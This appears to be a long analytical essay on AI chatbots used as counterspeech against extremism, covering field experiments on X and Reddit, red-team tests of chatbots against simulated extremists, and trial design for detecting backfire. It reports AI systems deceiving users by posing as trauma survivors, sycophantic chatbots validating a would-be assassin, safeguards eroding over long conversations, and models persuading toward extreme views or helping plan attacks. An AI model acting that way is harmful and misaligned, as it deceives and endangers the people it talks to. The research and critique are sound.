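
### Who started the argument

Someone who asks a chatbot whether historians have exaggerated the Holocaust has invited an answer, even an unwelcome one. Reactance theory predicts little resistance here, because the person chose to ask. The debunking experiments resemble this situation, although many participants didn't know that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Costello and colleagues note that conversations with AI tend to be free of judgement and hostility, which may make people less defensive.

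Someone may mention an extremist view while asking a chatbot for help with something else. Suppose a man asks it to improve his job application and adds that Jewish managers conspired to get him fired. If the chatbot drops the application to lecture him about antisemitism, it takes over a conversation he started for another purpose. If it ignores the remark, he may take that as agreement. It could instead finish the application, say briefly that being fired isn't evidence of a conspiracy, and offer to discuss it. He could then decide whether to continue, but nobody seems to have tested whether people resent this approach less than a lecture.

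When an AI replies to a stranger's post, the stranger has no say in whether the argument starts. If the reply is public, agreeing with it also means backing down in front of his friends. He can ignore it or block the account, which protects his freedom but ends the conversation.

Most AI counterspeech consists of unrequested replies, which had mixed results before AI wrote any of them. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 review, found studies in which counterspeech reduced hate and others in which it encouraged more.

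### A field experiment on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested AI replies on users who had just posted something hateful on X. In June and July 2024, they searched for posts containing words such as "muslim", "jew" and "parasite", then checked the posts by hand. They randomly assigned the users to get one of four kinds of reply or none, and analysed 2,664 of these users.

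Two kinds of reply were generic messages from short prewritten lists. Some encouraged empathy ("Imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love"), and others warned that hateful posts can have consequences for their writers. For the other two kinds, Meta's Llama 3 wrote an empathetic reply or a warning to fit the post. When someone called Joe Biden a Nazi, for example, the AI replied that this was disrespectful to people who had suffered under the Nazis.

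The replies came from accounts the researchers had designed to look like ordinary users, with unisex English names and occasional posts about sunsets. The researchers didn't disclose on the accounts that an AI had written any of the replies.

Over the next two weeks, the researchers checked whether people deleted the original post, and used software to measure how many hateful posts they wrote and how much the toxicity of their language changed. The table gives the averages.

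| Reply | Deleted the original post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The researchers then adjusted for people's earlier behaviour and compared each kind of reply with no reply. Generic warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per person (p = .022). AI empathy replies lowered the deletion rate by 2.9 percentage points (p = .035). The other ten comparisons, including all four for toxicity, were not statistically significant.

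### Did the AI replies backfire?

The lower deletion rate after AI empathy replies fits the definition of backfire, because the comparison group got no reply. But generic empathy replies lowered deletion almost as much, by 2.6 points (p = .055). If the five groups were the same size, about 38 people deleted their posts in the control group, 21 after a generic empathy reply and 20 after an AI one. So if the harm was real, it probably came from the appeal to empathy rather than from the AI.

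That appeal may have felt like a reproach. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025) complain in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* that studies of "empathy" often don't make clear whether they mean empathy for the victims or for the person who posted. In this experiment, the generic replies asked posters to feel for their victims but offered the posters no sympathy.

The apparent harm may also be due to chance. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. A standard correction for 12 comparisons requires a p-value below about .004, and neither the harm from AI empathy nor the benefit from generic warnings is close to that threshold. People who got AI empathy replies also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts than the control group, though this difference was not significant.

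Bär and colleagues also compared the AI replies directly with the generic ones, and two of the six comparisons were significant. People wrote 0.84 more hateful posts after an AI warning than after a generic one (p = .032), and toxicity was 2.8 points higher after AI empathy than after generic empathy (p = .048). These results suggest that the AI replies were less effective than the generic ones, but not that they were worse than no reply. People who got an AI warning averaged 9.16 hateful posts, compared with 9.07 in the control group, so most of the gap between the two warnings arose because people who got the generic one wrote fewer hateful posts than the control group.

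Even that gap can't be attributed to AI authorship, because the AI replies, unlike the generic ones, were tailored to each post. Some people may object more to a stranger who criticizes their own words than to a stock warning. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, the researchers would also have needed tailored replies written by people.

Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized the AI's writing and felt deceived, but this is a guess, because they didn't ask anyone. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, a report by Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), states as a finding that replies which made users feel deceived provoked a backlash and entrenched their hateful views. Bär and colleagues' experiment didn't measure users' views or whether they felt deceived.

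Results were worst among paying subscribers to X, whose posts the platform promotes. After AI empathy replies, they wrote more hateful posts than non-subscribers did (p = .012). Because this compares subscribers with non-subscribers, it doesn't show that the replies backfired in either group, but it is a good reason to study such users again.

An earlier experiment on Reddit, by Bilewicz and colleagues in 2021, had a more hopeful result. As Rogers describes it in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, a bot posing as a real man replied to verbally aggressive users in two forums. The share of their comments that were aggressive fell over the next 60 days, but barely changed for users in other forums. However, the researchers didn't randomly choose who got a reply, and the bot picked people who had just been aggressive, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean.

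### Replies that seem persuasive to other people

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) might seem to contradict the experiment on X. In the study, versions of Llama 2 replied to 128 toxic comments from American political forums on Reddit. Some versions received only the comment, while others also received earlier messages in the thread, the commenter's past comments, or both. Nearly 4,800 paid raters then judged samples of the replies, partly on how likely each reply was to make the commenter more civil.

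The version given both the thread and ten of the commenter's past comments scored higher than the version given only the toxic comment when raters couldn't see this background. When raters could see it, the significant gain in persuasiveness came from the version given the thread but not the past comments. Further training on Reddit conversations and examples of counterspeech made the replies worse. In one retrained version, about 9% of the replies were toxic, and 91% contained no recognizable appeal to the commenter to behave differently.

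The raters found the retrained versions less machine-like but also less persuasive. Sounding human therefore isn't enough to make a reply persuasive, although these replies had many other faults.

None of the 128 authors received a reply. The raters were guessing how a stranger would react, and they often disagreed. A reply that impresses an onlooker may also most annoy the person it is aimed at. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether they persuaded anyone, so their results don't conflict with those from X.

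### Is an AI a credible source?

A chatbot has no salary, religion or political career to protect, so a suspicious listener may find it harder to accuse of self-interest than an official or an imam. But a person or company writes its instructions, so the listener might accept that the chatbot is knowledgeable and still doubt the goodwill of whoever runs it.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points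 out of 100. AI-labeled messages moved opinions about 1 point less than human-labeled ones (confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more) and no less than unlabeled ones.

Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak opinions, so their results may not apply to someone committed to a movement. People can also trust a message less without being less persuaded by it. Rogers cites research in which people trusted counterspeech less when they learned that an AI had written it.

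Distrust of the company behind an AI is a bigger problem. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT argued against a mistaken economic belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

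Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without the warning and by 0.86 with it, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 22% with the warning, compared with 34% without it. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued more, rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

The chatbot still changed minds among ordinary party supporters who had read one short warning, but people who already think the chatbot is part of a plot may be much harder to persuade.

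### Saying what the AI is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure a week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group got no notice, and another got a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group got the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including what it should argue for and that it should conceal its aim.

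Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 with the label. Almost everyone in both groups knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing new from the label. With the card, support rose by only 6.3 points. On seven-point scales, people who saw the card rated the conversation as 0.6 points more manipulative than those who saw only the label, and counter-argued 0.5 points more. The card group also thought the campaign deserved harsher penalties.

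Anger hardly changed and stayed near the bottom of the scale, so this doesn't look like typical reactance. The disclosure didn't cause backfire on average either, since people still moved towards the chatbot's position. But everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with it, whereas outside an experiment some people would read the card and leave.

When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, the effect fell by only about 2 points, which could have been chance. The British card may have done more damage because it revealed that the AI had been told to deceive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell how much each mattered. A counter-extremism chatbot that hasn't been told to hide its purpose might lose less of its persuasive effect by disclosing it.

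Warning people about a chatbot doesn't always make them resist it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label again made no difference to how people saw a chatbot. Labels warning that it tended to flatter users lowered trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations but barely reduced its influence. People may be less inclined to resist a chatbot that agrees with them.

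These results don't settle what would happen on X, where people usually assume that a reply comes from a person. Many of them wouldn't know that an AI wrote it until they were told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their findings don't cover content in social media feeds.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. Members of this Reddit forum post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

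*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that ordinary AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. A second version used another AI model to read up to 100 of a person's past posts and comments and infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. It succeeded 18% of the time, so the profiling made no detectable difference. A third version, trained to imitate successful comments from the forum, succeeded 9% of the time.

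The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The success rates therefore omit more than half of the posts the AI replied to, perhaps including some whose authors disliked the exchange. The researchers also report that no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. This makes it less likely that people on X recognized Llama 3's writing, though some may have suspected it without saying so.

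Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that people in the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

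Members had invited disagreement, which is a real defence against the charge of starting an unwanted argument. But they hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, to have an AI infer their ethnicity or to read invented life stories. The stories were also part of what persuaded people. A reader may give extra weight to what a rape victim says about rape, and here an AI was falsely claiming to be one.

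Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

An ethics committee had approved the study. Afterwards the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the forum's moderators that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and involve the communities concerned, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

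Bär and colleagues also had ethics approval, and argued that people consent to public replies when they accept X's terms of service. That covers a reply from a stranger, but it is weak justification for an experiment, because few people who accept those terms expect researchers to track their posts for two weeks. The researchers avoided invented traumas, checked the AI's replies before posting them, and told people about the study afterwards, and fifteen people then withdrew. Asking for permission beforehand would probably have left out the most hostile users, whose reactions matter most.

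### Profiling and the definition of an extremist

An AI that approaches people without being asked needs some way to choose them. Suppose that 1% of a platform's million users are extremists, and that software correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 extremists and 49,500 other people, so about 85% of the messages would go to people who aren't extremists. Many of them would learn that software had flagged them as extremists. Most of the prevention programmes found to do harm singled out an ethnic or religious group or depended on surveillance, and this system could easily do the same.

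The errors would affect some groups more than others. Obermaier and colleagues cite research showing that software classifies Black Americans' speech as offensive more often than white Americans' speech. Rogers describes how Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli authorities then arrested him. Having a person read each post before a reply is sent could catch some of these mistakes, but it would give up much of the speed that makes AI attractive.

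Better software wouldn't settle what counts as extremism. Developers typically train such systems on posts labelled by several people, using the label most of them chose. That majority may miss a threat that a minority group would recognize, or label an unpopular but peaceful opinion as hateful. A government that runs the system also has an interest in which posts count as extremist. Obermaier and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use hate speech detection software to find dissidents.

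Once the system has found its targets, its operator can change what it argues for by rewriting its instructions. AI models without safeguards have proved about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, so a movement could use the same methods to find and recruit lonely or angry people. The researchers in Zurich drew a similar lesson from their own success, warning that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

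### The case for deploying it anyway

Supporters of AI counterspeech can reply that staying silent also harms people. Extremists approach people without asking permission and can already use AI to do it. Volunteers can't keep up, and the work exposes them to abuse. In one survey that Obermaier and colleagues cite, only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had ever responded to it. If nobody replies, the targets may conclude that everyone agrees with the attack.

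A reply is also milder than deleting a post or suspending an account. The person who posted can still speak, and everyone else sees an answer. Volunteers have sent unrequested replies for years, so if sending one is wrong, they have been acting wrongly too.

The strongest part of this case is that AI counterspeech doesn't need deception. In the experiments so far, AI labels have made no detectable difference to average persuasion, so a sender seems to lose little by using one. Profiling added almost nothing in the Zurich experiment, so the sender could leave that out too. Labeling replies and not profiling people would answer most of the objections to that experiment, but not the objection that software will pick the wrong people.

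But supporters also need evidence that the replies work. On X, prewritten warnings, which a platform can send without a language model, did at least as well as tailored AI replies. Scale may also change the effect. Unlike a single volunteer's reply, thousands of automated replies could drown out the human conversation or convince people that a campaign is targeting them.

AI could instead help people write their own counterspeech. Rogers describes a 2021 test in which charity staff used software that detected Islamophobic posts on Twitter and drafted replies. The staff often had to edit the drafts but said this was quicker than writing replies from scratch. A human sender can take responsibility for the reply and answer honestly if someone asks who wrote it. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much of a reply an AI can write before it needs a label.

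## Testing what a chatbot says to simulated extremists

Developers need to know how an AI responds to people with extremist views, whether it writes a whole reply or only drafts one for a volunteer. Few extremists would sign up for a test, so in most tests a researcher or a second AI model plays the part of one. The tester opens with a grievance or an extremist claim and keeps the conversation going for perhaps ten or twenty exchanges. Judges then score the chatbot's replies against a list of criteria.

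The test conversations are long because a chatbot may reject a claim in its first reply but accept it in its ninth. Testers are looking mainly for this kind of agreement, which is the opposite of the bossy message that provokes reactance.

### Agreeing to keep the user happy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users to keep their goodwill. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, give the example of a man who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after long conversations with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app. They say the chatbot never openly advocated terrorism, but its approval helped turn a private fantasy into what the man saw as a moral act. We can't tell from this one case whether he would have made the attempt without the chatbot.

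A sycophantic chatbot could backfire without provoking any reactance, because the user would enjoy the conversation. Developers who make a chatbot warmer and less commanding, as reactance research advises, therefore need to check that it hasn't also become more willing to agree with users.

### Ten systems, 1,800 replies

Dukić and colleagues work for ISD, the think tank behind Counter Conversations. With funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, they tested six general-purpose chatbots, three companion apps and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network that many far-right extremists use.

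The conversations concerned antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, two analysts played a user in three phases: curious and aggrieved, already convinced, and wanting to act. Each analyst held one ten-turn conversation with each system for every combination of subject and phase, so each system gave 180 replies (3 × 3 × 2 × 10). The first two messages were fixed. After that, the analysts improvised from a loose script, pressing harder where they found a weakness. Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and settled most of their disagreements by discussion.

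| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies (4 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

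Nine in ten of Arya's replies were high-risk. In one conversation, quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, Arya told the user to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of "trusted White men". Dukić and colleagues must be speaking narrowly when they write that no system encouraged violence.

The nine mainstream systems gave 54 high-risk replies, or one in 30, across 162 conversations. At most a third of the conversations could therefore have included a high-risk reply. The true share is probably lower, because a chatbot that has given one such reply is likely to give another in the same conversation. Analysts designed these conversations to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get high-risk replies.

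Companions averaged 2.0, compared with 1.5 for general-purpose chatbots, and gave 33 of the 54 high-risk replies. But Nomi gave 22 of those 33, and Character.ai had a lower average than Llama or Gemini. The analysts had also set up the companions as loyal, "edgy" friends who didn't judge, which may have made them more agreeable. Dukić and colleagues advise caution because they tested few companions.

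Average risk among the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in one conversation Nomi defended feminism at first but later said it would no longer do so. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. But the analysts may have caused some of the rise by pressing harder once they found a weakness. They could have separated the two explanations by sending the same late messages at the start of new conversations and comparing the replies.

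The mainstream average was almost the same for curious users (1.8), convinced users (1.6) and users who wanted to act (1.7). The researchers had expected firmer replies to users who wanted to act than to those who were merely curious.

They name Claude as the only model that consistently de-escalated. It recognized where a conversation was heading, suggested constructive things to do and encouraged the user to talk to someone he trusted. The user was an analyst playing a part, so these responses didn't calm anyone down. Claude's average risk score was the same on the first and last turns, and so close to the bottom of the scale that it could hardly have fallen.

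Dukić and colleagues suggest that, if independent evaluators test them first, such systems could help practitioners work with people at risk and even with committed extremists. Claude's replies are a reason to run those tests but don't show that the idea would work. The results apply only to the versions in the study, such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

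### The Elevate benchmark

In the Christchurch Call Foundation's test, called Elevate, an AI plays the user. Researchers base the opening messages on publicly observable extremist activity, according to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* A panel checks that the messages are realistic, and some of its members have worked with people leaving violent extremism.

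In the November 2026 interview with Jankowicz, Rice describes two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user wants information, and the chatbot should notice the danger and refuse or hold back part of the answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme.

The distinction is useful because refusal suits the first kind of user better than the second. A chatbot should refuse a man who wants arguments in praise of a massacre, but if it refuses to talk to a man who is angry about losing his job, he may look for someone who will. Dukić and colleagues make a similar point about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier, but the block didn't dissuade the attacker or stop them from using other chatbots.

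The foundation drew up its criteria in workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The most basic criterion is that a chatbot must avoid ideological escalation, whether by endorsing extremist ideas or introducing them. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice says a majority is enough because people disagree about where harm begins.

A majority rule is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it hides how the judges split. If two judges out of five think a reply is dangerous, the chatbot passes just as it would if none of them did, even though those two might be the ones who have worked with extremists. A developer would learn more from seeing how each kind of judge voted.

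Windeler and Rice also planned to compare AI judges with human experts, treating the experts' scores as the standard. Close agreement would show that AI judges can replace experts in scoring thousands of conversations, but not that the experts can tell which replies would do harm.

### Arguing for extremism on request

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tests whether a model will try to spread extreme views when told to. The researchers instruct the model to persuade a user of a statement and give it an opening message in which the user objects to that statement.

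Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly all of them, including on mass murder and torture, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 35%. When the researchers set Gemini 3 Pro to reason for longer before answering, its rate fell from about 90% to about 25%.

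GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 promoted conspiracy theories much more readily, refusing only 15–20% of the time. Similarly, in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to. A chatbot that rejects a user's conspiracy theory can still promote one when its operator asks.

That may help explain why Grok did so well in ISD's test. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, released a ranking of six models, described in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026). According to the news agency JNS, Claude came first with 80 points out of 100 and Grok last with 21. One of the League's tasks was to summarize an article denying the Holocaust and write talking points to support it, whereas ISD's analysts mostly played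 believers looking for conversation. Grok may contradict a believer but still write propaganda when asked, though the two tests may also have used different versions of it.

The results differ again when users ask for practical help. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and eight of ten chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

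Results may also depend on how testers reach the model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested the public websites of four chatbots separately from the interfaces their companies offer to developers. A charity building a counter-extremism chatbot would probably use a developer interface, so a good score for the public website might not apply to its product.

FAR.AI counts attempts at persuasion rather than successes. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* gives three reasons: experiments on people raise ethical problems, simulations can't reliably model beliefs, and an attempt that seems to fail may still influence someone vulnerable. Those are good reasons when testing whether a model will recruit for terrorists, because the attempt is objectionable even if it fails. But an attempt to talk someone out of extremism is worthwhile only if it works,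 so the number of attempts is a poor measure of a counter-extremism chatbot.

Google has also tried to measure whether manipulation succeeds. It reported under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing its most capable models, that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but that the company "did not see evidence" of greater success. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and think the new model is probably more persuasive. The doubling is Google's best estimate, but some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart. The data therefore fit no change about as well as a large one, so Google's null result offers little reassurance.

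The main worry about counter-narratives is that a listener could come away more extreme. Even a precise test of manipulation would miss this, because it could happen when a model argues honestly and openly.

### A perfect score and a lost user

A man might tell a chatbot that his rent has doubled, that three migrant families have moved onto his street and that politicians are replacing people like him. One chatbot might answer that no such plan exists, call the idea a racist conspiracy theory and give accurate population figures. Another might say that a doubled rent is a real hardship, ask how he is coping and suggest that a housing shortage explains the increase better than a plot does.

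The first reply would probably score 1 on ISD's scale, a score reserved for replies that explicitly reject harmful premises and don't validate grievances. The second would probably score 2, because ISD's description of low risk includes empathetic language. A strict judge might give it a 3 for partly validating a grievance.

Suppose that 100 such men get each reply. After the firm one, 40 leave in irritation and their belief in the plot rises by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while the other 60 stay and their belief falls by 10. The average falls by 4 points. After the gentle reply, only 10 leave, again with belief up by 5, and the other 90 lower their belief by 8. The average falls by 6.7, so the gentle reply does more good despite its worse score. If instead 50 men left after the firm reply with belief up by 15 points, and the other 50 still lowered theirs by 10, the reply would backfire,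 raising average belief by 2.5 points, but would still score a perfect 1.

The firm reply might just as easily be better. Firm arguments worked in the study by Rabb and colleagues, though the participants were paid volunteers. The judges' scores can't show which reply is better because they would be the same either way.

The same problem affects one of ISD's recommendations. Dukić and colleagues conclude that the most robust replies were detailed refutations with guidance or sources of support, which averaged 441 words. But by "robust" they mean that the judges gave these replies low risk scores. An angry user may not read a reply that long, and when Costello and colleagues had a chatbot keep its replies short, it reduced conspiracy beliefs at least as much as the standard version did.

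### Could an AI play an extremist?

If AI-played users reacted as real people do, developers could use them to look for resistance before exposing anyone to a new chatbot. Some tests prevent realistic reactions by design. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, instructs the AI playing the user to keep escalating however the chatbot responds. If an observer would say the character had backed off, the AI must rewrite its message. This design keeps the chatbot under steady pressure, but it can't show whether disagreement calms people or provokes them.

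Other tests let the simulated user react. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026), the user may calm down, stay tense or "escalate slightly", and another model rates the change from −2 to 2. A test like this could detect backfire, although the word "slightly" discourages the severe reactions that matter most.

Simulated users also tend to stay in the conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulates suicidal people and, after every message, rates how much danger they are in, but each conversation lasts 20 turns. A simulator that always answers would not reproduce silence, the most common reaction to ISD's Facebook outreach.

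The most encouraging comparison of simulated users with real people comes from *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). One of its assistants was wordy and dry, and it frustrated 13.4% of the real people who used it. The table shows how often it frustrated simulated users.

| Users | Became frustrated |
|---|---|
| Real people | 13.4% |
| Simulated, with average patience | 14.8% |
| Simulated, with little patience | 38.6% |
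| Simulated to end up frustrated | 77.4% |

The simulation with average patience came very close to the results from real people, while the one with a predetermined ending exaggerated frustration almost sixfold. The researchers could tell which simulation was more accurate only because they had those results. Nobody has measured how quickly neo-Nazis lose patience with a chatbot, so a developer who simulated them would have no way to choose between the 15% and the 39%. Boredom with a dull assistant is also very different from anger at hearing that one's movement is built on lies.

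*DeEscalWild* (2026) deals with tenser encounters. It uses 1,500 anonymized interactions to build simulated civilians for police officers who are learning to calm people down. Evaluators compare the simulated civilians' words with the transcripts, and an AI judge rates their realism. But a transcript records only how a civilian reacted to what the officer said. A simulation could match the transcript perfectly and still mispredict how that person would have reacted to a gentler officer, which someone choosing between two styles of reply needs to know.

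AI-played extremists may also be too easy to persuade. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), after one AI agent used persuasion to reinforce another's beliefs, the second agent rated those beliefs as more important and expressed more support for violent protest and more willingness to go to war. If a model this easily persuaded played a neo-Nazi, it might give in to arguments that a real neo-Nazi would reject, and the developer would then mistake a message that backfires for one that works.

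Researchers can check a simulator by rerunning published experiments with simulated participants. Simulated conspiracy believers, for example, should change their minds much less when the chatbot offers no facts, as real ones did, and a few should quit halfway. The published results would have to be newer than the simulator's training data, or it might just be reproducing results from that data. Predictions of backfire are harder to check because researchers have found few reliable cases in which real people got worse, so a simulator that never predicted backfire would currently pass nearly every available check.

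## Testing on people: how a trial could detect backfire before release

Simulated users can reveal a chatbot's obvious faults, but only a trial with real people who sympathize with extremism can show whether it makes them more extreme. Testing on them is risky, but releasing the chatbot untested would expose far more people to the same risk, and well-meant programmes have done harm before.

### Prevention programmes that did harm

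Scared Straight and similar American programmes took teenagers who were in trouble, or heading for it, to see prison life and meet inmates. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues) reviewed nine trials with 946 young people. In the seven trials with usable official records, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high after a visit as with no visit (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42% would have offended after one.

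This was backfire because the comparison groups received no intervention. Without those groups, officials would have seen only that 58% of the visitors stayed out of trouble, and might have called the programme a success.

Friendlier programmes can do harm too. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began near Boston in 1939, gave boys counselling and mentoring to keep them away from crime. Northeastern University reports that, according to findings published in 1978, these boys had committed more crimes than boys who got no such help.

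An intervention can also harm only the people at risk. In a British trial with 8,376 pupils, mindfulness lessons had no effect on average. But *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) found that pupils at high risk of mental health problems scored 1.47 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) worse on a depression scale a year later than similar pupils who had normal lessons.

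The researchers ran many tests and warn that they found no more significant results than chance would produce. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, report that the small negative effects had disappeared by the second year, although only about 42% of pupils in the larger of the trial's two cohorts were still taking part. Even a trial of this size left doubt about the effect on pupils at risk, because its designers had planned it to measure the average effect.

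*Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) describes a review of 112 group programmes in schools. Of the 15 with high-quality evaluations, five had at least one negative outcome, compared with five of the other 97. High-quality evaluations may be better at detecting harm, but they may also measure more outcomes, some of which will look bad by chance.

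### The harm to exclude

Suppose a charity has built a chatbot for adults who bring up extremist beliefs. The chatbot responds to their reasons for those beliefs and offers to connect them with people who can help. Before releasing it, the charity wants to know whether talking to the chatbot makes sympathizers more supportive of violence.

The charity needs a non-inferiority test rather than an ordinary trial of whether a treatment works. Drug regulators use non-inferiority tests to check that a treatment isn't unacceptably worse than the alternative. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies this test to safety as well as benefits, and allows comparison with no treatment.

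The charity first chooses a harm margin, the largest worsening it would tolerate. Here it is an increase of 0.1 standard deviations in support for violence one month after the conversation, or 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. The chatbot passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the margin. The table shows how the charity would interpret four possible results, all for people at risk.

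| People per group | Estimated worsening | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Passes |
| 2,100 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | Inconclusive |
| 2,100 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 | Backfire, perhaps beyond the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Backfire, but within the margin |

The last result is awkward because the chatbot passes even though it backfires. The European Medicines Agency notes that passing doesn't guarantee approval, since regulators still weigh risks against benefits. The charity should decide in advance what benefit would justify a small harm. I expect most charities would find that no benefit to ordinary users justifies making sympathizers more violent.

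If scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people at risk would otherwise score above some worrying level, even a worsening of 0.1, the size of the margin, raises that share to about 6.1%, or 1,100 more people among 100,000 such users. Halving the margin would halve the shift but require four times as many participants. The charity has to justify the margin by how much harm it could accept, and fix it before seeing any data, because nobody would trust a margin chosen afterwards.

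### Who counts as at risk

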